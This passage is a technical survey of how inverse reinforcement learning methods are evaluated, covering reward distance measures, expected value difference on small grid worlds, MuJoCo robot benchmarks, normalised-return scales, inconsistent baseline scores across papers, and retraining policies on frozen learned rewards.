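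VAL gives the reward with zeros on impossible moves a distance of 0 from the true reward, which is correct for the original three-state world. If a move from G back to B becomes possible, the optimal policy under the true reward is to alternate between B and G forever, collecting 1 on each lap. The other reward still gives −4 for each move from B to G, but it gives 0 for returning to B instead of the shaping bonus of 4.5 that would offset this, so its optimal policy stops at G. EPIC's distance of 0.78 is therefore misleading for the original world, but it reflects a real difference between the rewards that matters once the new move is added.

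Reward distances also differ in whether they measure average or worst-case error. EPIC and DARD average disagreement over the coverage distribution, so a small error that a planner can exploit repeatedly barely changes the distance, as with the loitering reward. STARC bounds the worst loss over all pairs of policies, including pairs that no training algorithm would produce. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that weaker criteria could allow more permissive distances.

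*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures of reward error from weakest to strictest. The weakest requires only that the best action under the estimated reward do well under the true reward. A stricter one compares the action probabilities of agents that choose noisily under each reward, and the strictest compares the numerical values themselves. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the trajectory alignment coefficient instead of training policies. This coefficient compares how two rewards rank whole trajectories.

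## Small simulated worlds where the true reward is known

The older and more common test computes the best policy for the recovered reward, then measures how much of the true reward that policy earns. This shows how an agent would behave, which distances between rewards do not. In a world of at most a few thousand states, a planner can find the policy exactly, so a poor score is due to the recovered reward and not a failure of training. Ng and Russell used grid worlds of this size in 2000, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, October 2026) still used one.

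### Expected value difference and inverse learning error

The usual score is the expected value difference (EVD), which Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced:

EVD = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ) | π*] − E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ) | π̂]

Here R is the true reward, π* is an optimal policy for R, and π̂ is an optimal policy for the recovered reward. Both terms use R, so the recovered reward affects EVD only through π̂. EVD is never negative, and it is zero when π̂ is also optimal for R.

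Arora and Doshi recommend a close relative, the inverse learning error (ILE):

ILE = ‖V(π_E) − V(π̂)‖ₚ

V(π) lists the true value of policy π in every state, and p selects the norm. With p = 1 the error is the sum of the absolute differences over states, and with p = ∞ it is the largest one. EVD instead averages over starting states. ILE also compares the learner with the expert, π_E, rather than with an optimal policy, so a learner that improves on a flawed expert has a positive error.

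A five-cell corridor shows what these scores miss. The agent starts in cell 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. At each step it can stay or move one cell left or right, but it cannot move left from cell 1. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The optimal policy always moves right. Its return is 10 from cell 4, 9.90 from cell 3, 9.80 from cell 2 and 9.70 from cell 1, an average of 9.85.

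Suppose one method recovers a "hurry" reward of −1 for every step and nothing for reaching cell 5. This reward is badly wrong, because it gives no value to the only thing the demonstrator wants. But moving right is the quickest way to end the penalties, so the EVD is 0.

Another method recovers the true reward plus a mistaken bonus of 0.1 for each step the agent stays in cell 1. Staying there forever returns 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while going to cell 5 returns 9.70, so the agent never leaves. From cell 2 it goes back to cell 1, because 0.99 × 10 = 9.90 is more than the 9.80 it would get by going to cell 5. The agent therefore earns no true reward from two of the four starting cells. The EVD is (9.70 + 9.80)/4 = 4.88, about half the available return, even though the error affects only one cell and is 1% of the main reward.

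In the last column of the table, cell 1 also has a door that ends the episode and gives no reward. Under the hurry reward, the agent now leaves through this door from cells 1 and 2.

| Recovered reward | EVD | ILE, p = ∞ | Cells with the expert's action | EVD with the extra door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Hurry | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 4.88 |
| Bonus in cell 1 | 4.88 | 9.80 | 2 of 4 | 4.88 |

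A reward of zero has no definite EVD because the score depends on how the planner breaks ties. The EVD is 0 if ties are broken in favor of moving right and 9.85 if they are broken in favor of staying put.

The score also depends on which policy is evaluated. Levine and colleagues score the optimal deterministic policy, because scoring a noisy one would penalise methods that do not assume a noisy expert. Rusu and colleagues report scores for both kinds of policy. With a noisy policy, the scale of the recovered reward affects the score. EVD is also measured in the units of the true reward, so comparing results between worlds requires dividing it by the available return.

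### Comparing actions, features and visited states

Other measures compare the learner's behaviour with the expert's without using the true reward. The simplest is the share of states in which the two choose the same action. Arora and Doshi describe a version that counts only the state-action pairs in the demonstrations. If every demonstration in the corridor starts in cell 3, the reward with the bonus scores 100% on that version, although it fails from cells 1 and 2. Measuring matching actions can also penalise a learner for taking a different but equally short route across an open grid.

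The difference in feature expectations is ‖μ(π̂) − μ(π_E)‖, where μ is the list of feature totals that Abbeel and Ng's method matches. Simpler measures can lead to a different conclusion. In the driving tests of *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, average speed alone would have suggested that one variant of a competing method had learned the task, because it exceeded the expert's average speed. But its feature expectations were much further from the expert's than those of the paper's own method, FIRL.

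A third measure compares how often each policy visits each state. The discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s is

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

and the total variation distance between two policies is ½ Σ |d_E(s) − d_π(s)|, from 0 for identical visits to 1 for no overlap. In the corridor, suppose both agents start in cell 1 and an agent that reaches cell 5 counts as remaining there. The learner with the bonus is then 0.99 from the expert. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ d_E(s) log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), is infinite in this case, because the learner never visits cells that the expert does.

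Some papers evaluate the probabilities that a fitted model assigns to behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) reports the probability of held-out trajectories under the fitted model, alongside expected value difference (EVD). Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues compare the learned action probabilities with those in the demonstrations, and the learned state values with the true ones, using 4 to 512 trajectories. A good match on action probabilities is evidence that the model imitates the demonstrations, but not that it has recovered the true reward.

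### The standard worlds

Gridworld is the simplest of these worlds. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) uses versions with four randomly placed goals on a 10 × 10 grid or six on a 15 × 15 grid. The reward is 1 at each goal and 0 in every other cell.

Levine and colleagues introduced Objectworld, a grid on which coloured objects lie at random. The agent can move in four directions or stay, and 30% of the time it goes in a different random direction. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of an object with outer colour 2. It has a negative reward if only the first condition holds, and zero reward otherwise. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors.

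The IRL method receives the distance from each cell to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, which gives four numbers per cell when there are two colours. In another version it receives yes-or-no features for whether each distance is below 1, 2, 3 and so on, or 128 features on a 32 × 32 grid. A weighted sum of the four distances cannot express the reward, because being near colour 1 is good or bad depending on colour 2.

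The same paper uses a simulated highway, modelled on the FIRL driving tests and similar work by Abbeel and Ng. The agent drives on three lanes at up to four times the speed of the traffic, which is made up of civilian and police cars and motorcycles. In the main task, it should drive as fast as possible but stay at or below double the traffic's speed when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. This reward is also non-linear, because whether high speed is good or bad depends on whether a police vehicle is near.

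*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduced Binaryworld, a grid in which every cell is randomly blue or red. A cell's features are the nine colours in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. Its reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Of the 512 possible blocks, 126 give a positive reward and 126 a negative one, and changing a single cell from red to blue can turn a positive reward into a negative one.

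The demonstrations come from a planner that knows the true reward, usually with some noise in its actions. Levine and colleagues sample them from the maximum-entropy policy, which makes mistakes more often when they lose less reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues take the optimal policy and add 30% random actions.

To check whether a reward carries over, the experimenter generates a new world by the same rules and gives the IRL method no demonstrations there. The recovered reward assigns a number to each new cell based on its features, and the planner and the EVD calculation run as before. Levine and colleagues use four new worlds for each training world and repeat the experiment eight times. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) tests its rewards on 1,000 new grid problems. A reward that only lists a number for each old cell cannot be tested this way, and a reward that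 relies on the wrong features, like the hurry reward in the corridor, may pass in the old world but fail in new ones.

### Gaussian processes and neural networks on Objectworld

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL, which represents the reward as a Gaussian process, so that states with similar features get similar rewards. It also learns how much each feature should count towards similarity, so it can learn to ignore irrelevant features. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a linear reward, with a variant of maximum-entropy IRL that favours few non-zero weights, and with FIRL.

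Levine and colleagues varied the number of eight-step demonstrations from 4 to 128 on 32 × 32 Objectworlds. With 16 or more, GPIRL consistently recovered rewards whose policies did as well as those from the true reward, both in the training world and in new ones. Sixteen demonstrations cover at most 128 of the world's 1,024 cells. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL did equally well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. The other methods improved with more data but still did worse, which Levine and colleagues attribute to the linear reward in maximum-entropy IRL and to FIRL's assumption that the expert is optimal.

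In the highway experiments with yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the older methods on the highways that supplied the demonstrations, but far better on new highways. The older methods had recovered rewards that worked in the training traffic but didn't capture that speed near the police was the problem. Measuring EVD only in the training world would have hidden most of this difference.

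Levine and colleagues also published their source code and full result tables, which cover five further methods that did worse. This made Objectworld easy to reuse. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it instead of the usual control tasks because readers can see the recovered reward as a heat map.

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced GPIRL's Gaussian process with a small neural network. Their method, DeepIRL, computes how often the current policy and the expert visit each state, and uses the difference to adjust the network. On Objectworld, GPIRL found a good reward from few demonstrations, and DeepIRL needed more to match it. DeepIRL also overfitted slightly more as distractors increased. Its advantage there was that the computation needed to evaluate its reward does not grow with the number of demonstrations.

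The ranking reversed on Binaryworld, where DeepIRL learned the counting rule. GPIRL needed many more demonstrations and gave wrong rewards to colour patterns it had not seen. A Gaussian process tends to give similar rewards to patterns that differ in one cell, but in Binaryworld the true rewards of such patterns can be very different. A third method, which builds rewards from logical combinations of features, did about as well as GPIRL on Objectworld but poorly on Binaryworld, because it would need a separate combination for each of the 512 patterns.

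These experiments show which kinds of reward each method can represent. They are weaker evidence about which method is better in general, because each team introduced its world together with the method that does best in it. Levine and colleagues say they chose their tasks to be hard for linear methods, and that maximum-entropy IRL should do about as well as GPIRL when good linear features are available.

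Rusu and colleagues use a reward based on distance in a curved space. On 32 × 32 Objectworlds with 50 objects and 16 repeats per condition, their method had a lower expected value difference (EVD) than linear maximum-entropy IRL and DeepIRL, both in the training worlds and in four new ones. They did not compare it with GPIRL, which had matched the true reward on the same kind of world 15 years earlier, so the result does not show an improvement on the best earlier score.

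### Planning with a shorter horizon than the expert's

Most IRL experiments give the method the expert's discount factor. Xu and colleagues asked whether a smaller one, which gives less weight to distant rewards, might work better when demonstrations are few. In the corridor above, the mistaken bonus is worth 10 to an agent that stays in cell 1 when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.9, it is worth only 1, while reaching cell 5 from cell 1 is still worth 7.29. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 therefore goes right from every cell and has an EVD of 0 under the true γ of 0.99, even though the recovered reward still contains the mistaken bonus.

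Their theorem describes the trade-off. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ̂ the one used for learning and planning, N the number of recorded state-action pairs and R_max the largest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of value in any state is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ̂)² · √(ln(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + (γ₀ − γ̂)R_max/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

|Π| counts the policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term is the cost of estimating the reward from limited data and grows with γ̂. The second is the cost of planning too short and falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. A value in between can therefore give the smallest bound.

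The theorem gives a very weak guarantee, and the experiments are better evidence. With 100 states, 100 recorded pairs, γ₀ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 99% of the largest possible return for every γ̂, even if |Π| is 1. The argument that |Π| grows with γ̂ also requires the immediately best action in each state to be the same for all the rewards under consideration. Otherwise, any policy can be made optimal at every discount factor by giving a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for departing from it.

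Xu and colleagues tested two Gridworlds and two 10 × 10 Objectworlds, one with a linear reward, and drew ten worlds of each kind. The true discount factor was 0.99. They adapted Ng and Russell's linear-programming method and maximum-entropy IRL, varied the horizon, and counted the states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert. In all four tasks, with both methods and at every amount of data, the horizon with the fewest errors was shorter than the true one. With limited data, the error count typically fell and then rose sharply as the horizon grew.

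The best horizon was long with very few demonstrations, because planning ahead helped the method predict actions in states it had not seen. With more demonstrations, the best horizon shortened and then lengthened again, whereas the bound suggests it would only lengthen. When data were plentiful, the linear-programming method made few errors even at very short horizons, where it does little more than copy actions.

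A user can find a good horizon without knowing the true reward. Xu and colleagues tried 20 random discount factors below 0.99, learning from 80% of the recorded pairs with each, and kept the factor that best predicted the other 20%. The resulting policies made almost as few errors as those chosen by checking every state, and fewer than policies learned with the true discount factor.

Two details limit the result. First, the study counts differing actions as a proxy for lost value, but equally short routes on a grid can differ in their actions without any loss of value. Second, according to the appendices of the study's preprint, *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the maximum-entropy experiments collected new demonstrations for each horizon while keeping the total number of steps fixed. The true horizon was 20 steps, so a horizon of 5 came with four times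 as many trajectories, each from a random starting state. Some of the shorter horizon's advantage may come from that wider coverage. The linear-programming results support the same conclusion and are not affected by this difference in coverage.

The finding also complicates comparisons between methods. If two methods both use the true discount factor and one overfits more at long horizons, their EVD ranking partly reflects the choice of horizon.

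### Limits of small worlds

In small worlds, researchers can calculate the error exactly and repeat an experiment on many random draws with little computation. The exact calculation requires a full list of states and transitions. A 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 states, but a grid over ten of a robot's joint angles and speeds, with only ten values for each, would have ten billion.

The features supplied to the method are also unusually good. In Objectworld, they include the distances that define the reward, along with some distractors. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a harder version in which the network received only the location of each object and had to derive the distances itself. It needed more demonstrations but approached the same score. The researchers point out that learned features could not have done better than the supplied ones, because the true reward is a direct function of the supplied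 features. The experiment cannot show how well a method works when nobody knows the right features.

Tests of transfer to new worlds are limited because the objects move but the size of the grid, the number of colours and the effects of actions stay the same. The demonstrations can also favour methods whose assumptions they match. Levine and colleagues sampled their artificial demonstrations from the same noisy model that GPIRL and maximum-entropy IRL assume, which puts FIRL at a disadvantage. However, GPIRL did similarly well with human drivers on the simulated highway.

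Papers also use different versions of the same world. Xu and colleagues allow nine actions with 10% random moves, and their non-linear Objectworld attaches the penalty to the other colour. The 2017 paper on conditional choice probabilities uses a 16 × 16 grid. EVDs from different papers therefore cannot be compared, even when the worlds have the same name.

Exact planning also hides differences in how easily an agent can learn from a reward, which matter in practice. In the corridor, a perfect planner finds the same policy from the hurry reward and the true reward, but an agent learning by trial and error gets a signal at every step from the hurry reward and none from the true reward until it happens to reach cell 5. A similar effect appeared even on grids in the 2012 Gaussian-process study, where reinforcement learning converged faster on rewards from the study's own two methods than on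 those from a linear method. An EVD computed by exact planning doesn't measure this difference, so it can't show when a correct reward is too hard to learn from.

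## Simulated robots with trained experts

Exact planning is impractical for robots, so most papers on deep IRL, which represents rewards and policies as neural networks, use reinforcement learning in a physics simulator instead. The experimenter first trains a policy on the simulator's built-in reward until it performs well, then records this expert's states and actions over a few episodes. The IRL method gets those records but not the built-in reward, and alternates between updating its own reward and improving a policy on that reward. Finally, the experimenter runs the learned policy and adds up the built-in reward it earns.

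This is in-loop evaluation, because it scores the policy that the method trained alongside a changing reward. The test doesn't require freezing the reward or training a second policy on it. Skipping these steps saves compute but limits what the test can show.

### The robots and their built-in rewards

Most of these experiments use the simulator MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Five of its tasks recur, and in each one a robot should move forward as fast as it can. *WarpSAC* (2026) gives their sizes in version 4 of the tasks:

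| Task | Body | Numbers describing the state | Motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, moving in a vertical plane | 11 | 3 |
| Walker2d | Two legs and a torso, in a plane | 17 | 6 |
| HalfCheetah | A flat running cheetah, in a plane | 17 | 6 |
| Ant | Four legs, in three dimensions | 27 | 8 |
| Humanoid | Torso, arms and legs, in three dimensions | 376 | 17 |

The built-in reward at each step is a weighted sum of up to four terms:

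R = forward speed + upright bonus − control cost − contact cost

The control cost penalises strong motor commands, and the contact cost penalises hard impacts. According to *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HalfCheetah's reward has only the speed and control terms, Hopper's adds the upright bonus, and Humanoid's adds both the upright bonus and the contact cost. Walker2d has the same terms as Hopper. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes Ant's reward as including a reward for moving forward, a bonus for staying healthy, and costs for control and contact. In every task except HalfCheetah, the episode ends when the robot falls, so a learned reward that happens to be positive everywhere already encourages the robot to stay up.

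The bonus for staying upright can make up most of the total reward. By default it is 1 per step for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant and 5 per step for Humanoid. A full episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a Humanoid that stands still without falling earns nearly 5,000. That is about 90% of the 5,501 that the Humanoid expert averages in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, which introduces the IRL method PIRO.

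Tasks with the same name can also differ. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) uses versions of Hopper, Ant and Humanoid that have their own rules for ending an episode and rewards that include terms for height and posture. Returns from these versions can't be compared with returns from the standard ones.

Adroit is a simulated human-like hand with 24 joints. The usual IRL task is to turn a pen in its fingers to a target orientation. Some of the widely shared demonstrations for Adroit come from people instead of trained policies.

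### Where the demonstrations come from

When each research group trains its own experts, a difference between two papers' scores may come from the experts. D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour from 2020, gave groups a shared source of demonstrations. Justin Fu and Sergey Levine, who also co-wrote the AIRL paper, built D4RL with colleagues for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed log that includes the rewards. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) still describes that as D4RL's purpose.

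D4RL deliberately includes mediocre data because an offline learner should be able to improve on it. One of its tiers is an even mix of expert and medium-quality behaviour. IRL papers usually take trajectories from the expert tier and ignore the recorded rewards. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) takes both its expert and its supplementary demonstrations from D4RL.

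Minari, a newer library, hosts D4RL datasets along with its own MuJoCo collection. *Minari* (2026) describes expert, medium and simple tiers for most of the running robots. The tiers rank agents by average return, and a higher tier is not better in every respect. The Ant expert gallops fast but sometimes falls, while the medium agent walks quickly and stably. A single recorded gallop without a fall gives an IRL method no evidence that the expert risks falling.

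### Normalised return

Raw returns differ greatly between tasks, so many papers rescale them:

normalised return = (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

A random policy then scores 0 and the expert scores 1, or 100 in D4RL's version. The result depends on whose expert supplies R_expert. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, normalise by their own expert's return, which is 5,100 on HalfCheetah. D4RL's reference is 12,135, according to *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Minari's expert is 1.34 times as strong as D4RL's, and *WarpSAC* uses the score of a recent algorithm after five million steps of training. A HalfCheetah that returns 5,100 is an expert on the first scale and a poor runner on the last:

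| Source of the reference | Return that scores 100 | Score for a return of 5,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Karimi and Ebadzadeh | 5,100 | 100 |
| D4RL | 12,135 | 43 |
| *Minari* | about 16,300 | about 33 |
| *WarpSAC* | 18,165 | 29 |

Even when results use the same scale, the demonstrations do not always score 100. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives each method a single trajectory per task from D4RL's expert data, with the actions removed for most methods. The trajectories for the four tasks score 113, 88, 107 and 117. A learner that copied the second one perfectly would appear to fall 12 points short of the expert.

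### How much of the expert the learner sees

A D4RL expert dataset holds about a million steps, but an IRL experiment typically uses only one to ten trajectories of 1,000 steps each. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses five trajectories per task and labels its experts on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant as imperfect.

Many papers thin the trajectories further, keeping only every 20th step, to make behavioural cloning harder. Ho and Ermon did this in their original GAIL experiments, which left about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory. Cloning has to learn the whole policy from the remaining pairs, whereas an adversarial method uses them only to learn which states the expert tends to visit and can fill the gaps by running the simulator. On HalfCheetah, keeping one step in 20 gives one snapshot per simulated second, which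 is still enough to show the range of poses in a gallop.

Thinning therefore widens the gap between cloning and IRL by design, so a paper that reports a large gap should also report whether it thinned the data. Cloning can also do poorly without thinning. In the PIRO experiments, which use one complete trajectory per running task, cloning earns only 2% to 28% of the expert's return.

Thinning also leaves records that are no longer consecutive time steps. A method whose reward depends on the next state, as AIRL's does through its shaping term, needs each retained step to include the state that followed it.

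### Current practice

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much the design varies.

PIRO updates the reward and the policy in turn, and limits how far each update can move the reward so that training stays stable. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward as Python code, and an evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate expert states from other states, as measured by AIRL's classification loss. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) learns a reward from a fixed log without training a policy, by alternating between updating the reward and updating a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the Q-function. RIZE (Karimi and Ebadzadeh) represents the reward implicitly through the Q-function, as IQ-Learn does, and pulls it towards targets that adapt during training. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*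 (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LFIRL, which fits a generative model to the expert's actions, derives a Q-function from it and computes the reward last.

| Method | Demonstrations | Tasks | Measure | Runs | Reward tested apart from the in-loop policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIRO | 1 trajectory from trained policies that earlier IRL papers used; 10 human ones for the pen | The five running tasks, three ant mazes, Adroit pen | Return | 5 | Only in a grid world and a lunar-lander game |
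| GRACE | 10 or 200 trajectories for GAIL, 200 for AIRL | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | Return | 5 | Yes, for GRACE's own reward |
| BiCQL-ML | 1 or 10 trajectories, following GAIL's set-up | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | Return, shown as curves | "42 random seeds" | Yes, for BiCQL-ML's own reward |
| RIZE | 3 or 10 trajectories from a trained policy | Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid | Return relative to the expert's | 5 | No |
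| LFIRL | Same number for every method within a task | Point mazes, a robot kitchen, block pushing, Adroit pen | Success, subtasks completed, correlation with the true reward | 5 | Yes |

Park's phrase is ambiguous because it could mean 42 runs, more than eight times as many as in any other row, or a single run with the seed 42, a customary choice among programmers. BiCQL-ML and GRACE are also hard to compare with their baselines, because each trains a policy on its recovered reward, while baselines such as GAIL and behavioural cloning are scored on the policy they learned directly. Park's method learns the reward without a simulator but uses one to train the policy that is scored, whereas behavioural cloning never trains in a simulator.

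The way a paper plots its results can matter as much as the number of runs. One of RIZE's main figures shows only the best 25% of episode returns across five seeds. A policy that ran like the expert in a quarter of its episodes and fell over in the rest could appear to match the expert. Karimi and Ebadzadeh say the figure is meant to show whether a method converges to expert-level behaviour, and another figure plots normalised return without that selection. RIZE's shaded bands cover half a standard deviation, so the spread looks narrower than in papers that shade a full standard deviation.

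### The same baselines, different scores

A baseline such as GAIL gets noticeably different scores in different papers, so the experiment doesn't measure a stable property of a method. The table gives returns for GAIL and AIRL from the PIRO and GRACE papers. The percentages for PIRO are relative to the expert, and those for GRACE are relative to a policy trained on the true reward with the standard algorithm PPO.

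| Task | GAIL, 1 trajectory (PIRO) | GAIL, 10 (GRACE) | GAIL, 200 (GRACE) | AIRL, 1 (PIRO) | AIRL, 200 (GRACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,536 (97%) | 1,902 (86%) | 2,056 (93%) | 14 (under 1%) | 2,028 (92%) |
| Walker2d | 4,158 (75%) | 790 (30%) | 1,982 (74%) | 73 (1%) | 2,108 (79%) |
| Ant | 997 (17%) | 3,871 (62%) | 5,521 (88%) | 991 (17%) | 4,308 (69%) |
| Humanoid | 508 (9%) | 4,772 (74%) | 6,521 (101%) | 281 (5%) | 6,512 (101%) |

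On Walker2d, GAIL does as well relative to each paper's reference with one trajectory in the PIRO paper as with 200 in the GRACE paper, so more demonstrations can't explain its result in the PIRO paper. The order of task difficulty also differs. In the PIRO paper, GAIL copes with Hopper and Walker2d but fails on Ant and Humanoid, while in the GRACE paper its worst task with ten trajectories is Walker2d.

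The two groups' experiments differ in several ways, including the demonstrators. Sapora and colleagues also used a different physics engine, Brax, so the raw returns cannot be compared and the percentages can be compared only roughly. The PIRO experiments use the same running demonstrations as the earlier method f-IRL, yet f-IRL scores only 244 on Walker2d and −0.7 on HalfCheetah, where the experts score 5,525 and 12,266. This may be because the researchers standardised batch sizes and training steps while keeping each baseline's other settings, which can hurt a method tuned for different values.

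Low scores can also mislead readers about how a method fails. On Ant, five of PIRO's twelve baselines score between 924 and 997, around 17% of the expert's score. An ant that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000, so it is more likely that these robots barely moved than that they ran poorly.

The other papers disagree in similar ways. Discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) is a more sample-efficient relative of GAIL. With one trajectory on Hopper, it reaches 91% of the expert's return in the PIRO paper, while Park finds it highly unstable. Karimi and Ebadzadeh call IQ-Learn their only competitive baseline. In the PIRO paper, IQ-Learn's return on HalfCheetah is 3,826, which is 31% of that paper's expert return but would be 75% of the expert return in the RIZE paper.

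The choice of baseline can change the result of a comparison. On Walker2d, GRACE scores 2,072 with one language model and 2,229 with another, far above GAIL's 790 with ten trajectories. When GAIL has 200 trajectories, GRACE's lower score is only 90 above GAIL's. That GRACE score has a standard deviation of 576 over five seeds, so its standard error alone is about 258, and the difference could easily be chance. On Humanoid, GAIL and AIRL with 200 trajectories both beat GRACE by about 600, which Sapora and colleagues attribute to the language model's difficulty in reading long lists of numbers.

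### What a high in-loop return establishes

If a policy matches the expert's return after one demonstrated trajectory, while behavioural cloning reaches 7% of that return, the policy has clearly learned something that cloning missed. The method has used the simulator to learn competent behaviour from a few demonstrations. When imitation is the only aim, matching the expert's return is direct evidence of success, and a retraining test would add little.

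A high return is weaker evidence that the robot behaves like the expert, because the return adds speed, balance and effort into one number. A Humanoid that shuffles along carefully can match one that walks faster and sometimes falls. Four of PIRO's five running policies score higher than their experts, by between 1% and 8%. Exact copies would not consistently outscore their experts, but some of the excess may be noise, since the paper's main table gives no spread.

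The trained policy's performance establishes very little about the reward. GAIL can imitate perfectly and still end with a constant reward. With other methods, too, the policy may owe its skill to earlier versions of the reward. The robot might have learned to stay upright from one version and to run from a later one, and the final version might only correct small errors near the expert's gait. A newly initialised robot spends its first episodes falling over, in states where no one has checked the final reward.

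The PIRO paper's wording obscures this gap, because it presents its table of returns under the heading of reward recovery as well as policy imitation. Its direct comparison of a recovered reward with the true one is in a 7 × 7 grid world, where the true reward is minus the distance to a target and the recovered reward has a similar pattern. This is useful evidence that the method can recover a simple reward, but it does not test the reward recovered for the running Humanoid.

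Chen and colleagues test rewards more directly, by comparing recovered and true rewards on the same state-action samples. On the Adroit pen, the Pearson correlation is 0.79 for LFIRL, 0.78 for the maximum-likelihood method ML-IRL and 0.75 for AIRL. In the PIRO paper's pen task, the in-loop policies of ML-IRL and AIRL return −251 and −594, worse than cloning's 44. The two experiments differ in more than the measure, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a policy can fail while the recovered reward still resembles the true one. The correlations are also raw, so potential shaping can distort them.

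### Whether these tasks still separate methods

The running tasks no longer separate the leading methods well, because top scores are already so close to the expert's that a better imitator has little room to show its advantage. In the PIRO table, PIRO earns between 93% and 108% of the expert's return on all five tasks, and ML-IRL earns between 87% and 101%. The table also shows enormous gaps at lower scores, but these are hard to read as fixed differences between methods, since GAIL and AIRL both reach expert level on Humanoid in the GRACE results.

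The amount of expert data also affects how methods compare. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports offline learning on whole datasets. On Ant's expert data, five methods score between 0.997 and 1.012, where 1 is expert level, though another scores only 0.319. Differences return when the data is cut to a single trajectory. The experiment then mainly measures how well each method learns from scarce data, often under settings chosen by developers of competing methods.

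Methods fall further short of the expert on harder tasks. In the PIRO paper's ant mazes, where the four-legged robot must also find its way to a goal, PIRO earns 72% of the expert's return in the smallest maze, 35% in the medium one and 77% in the largest. No baseline earns more than 34% in any of them. On the pen task, PIRO scores 254 against the demonstrators' 1,063, and cloning beats every other baseline that ran, which the methods' ranks on Walker2d would not have predicted.

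*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the old robots but uses demonstrations with different goals. A Hopper may be hopping forward, hopping backward or balancing, and the method has to work out that several goals are present. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the robots, and lists "toy locomotion tasks" among the shortcomings of existing benchmarks. The library has nine humanoid robots, four quadrupeds and three models of the human body, with demonstrations adapted from human motion capture. It includes GAIL, and it scores a policy by how closely the robot's joints and limbs follow the recorded motion. That measure would detect a Humanoid that earned its return by standing still, but it too evaluates only the policy, not the recovered reward.

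## Experiments that freeze the reward and train a new policy

Retraining from scratch tests the final reward on its own, which in-loop evaluation does not do:

1. Run the IRL method to the end and freeze the reward it finishes with.
2. Discard the policy that trained alongside the reward, including its value estimates and stored experience, and start a new policy with random weights.
3. Train the new policy on the frozen reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, for a fixed number of simulator steps.
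4. Run the trained policy and add up the ground-truth reward it earns.

It helps to train another policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps. If that policy also falls short of the expert, the frozen reward is not the only cause of the shortfall. The experiment needs several runs of the IRL method and several retrainings on each recovered reward, because each run produces a different reward and each retraining on the same reward produces a different policy.

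Few papers have made this test their main subject. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier versions mostly appeared in short sections of papers about other topics, such as half a page in a 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues.

### Why a good in-loop policy can come with a bad reward

The five-cell corridor used earlier for expected value difference shows how the two scores can differ. Entering cell 5 earns 10, and the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose every demonstration starts in cell 3 and goes straight right, for a return of 9.90, and an IRL method trains its policy until it does the same. From then on, neither the expert nor the learner visits cells 1 and 2, so new data no longer constrain the reward there. If the reward is a neural network, later updates can still change its values in those cells, because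 all cells share the same weights.

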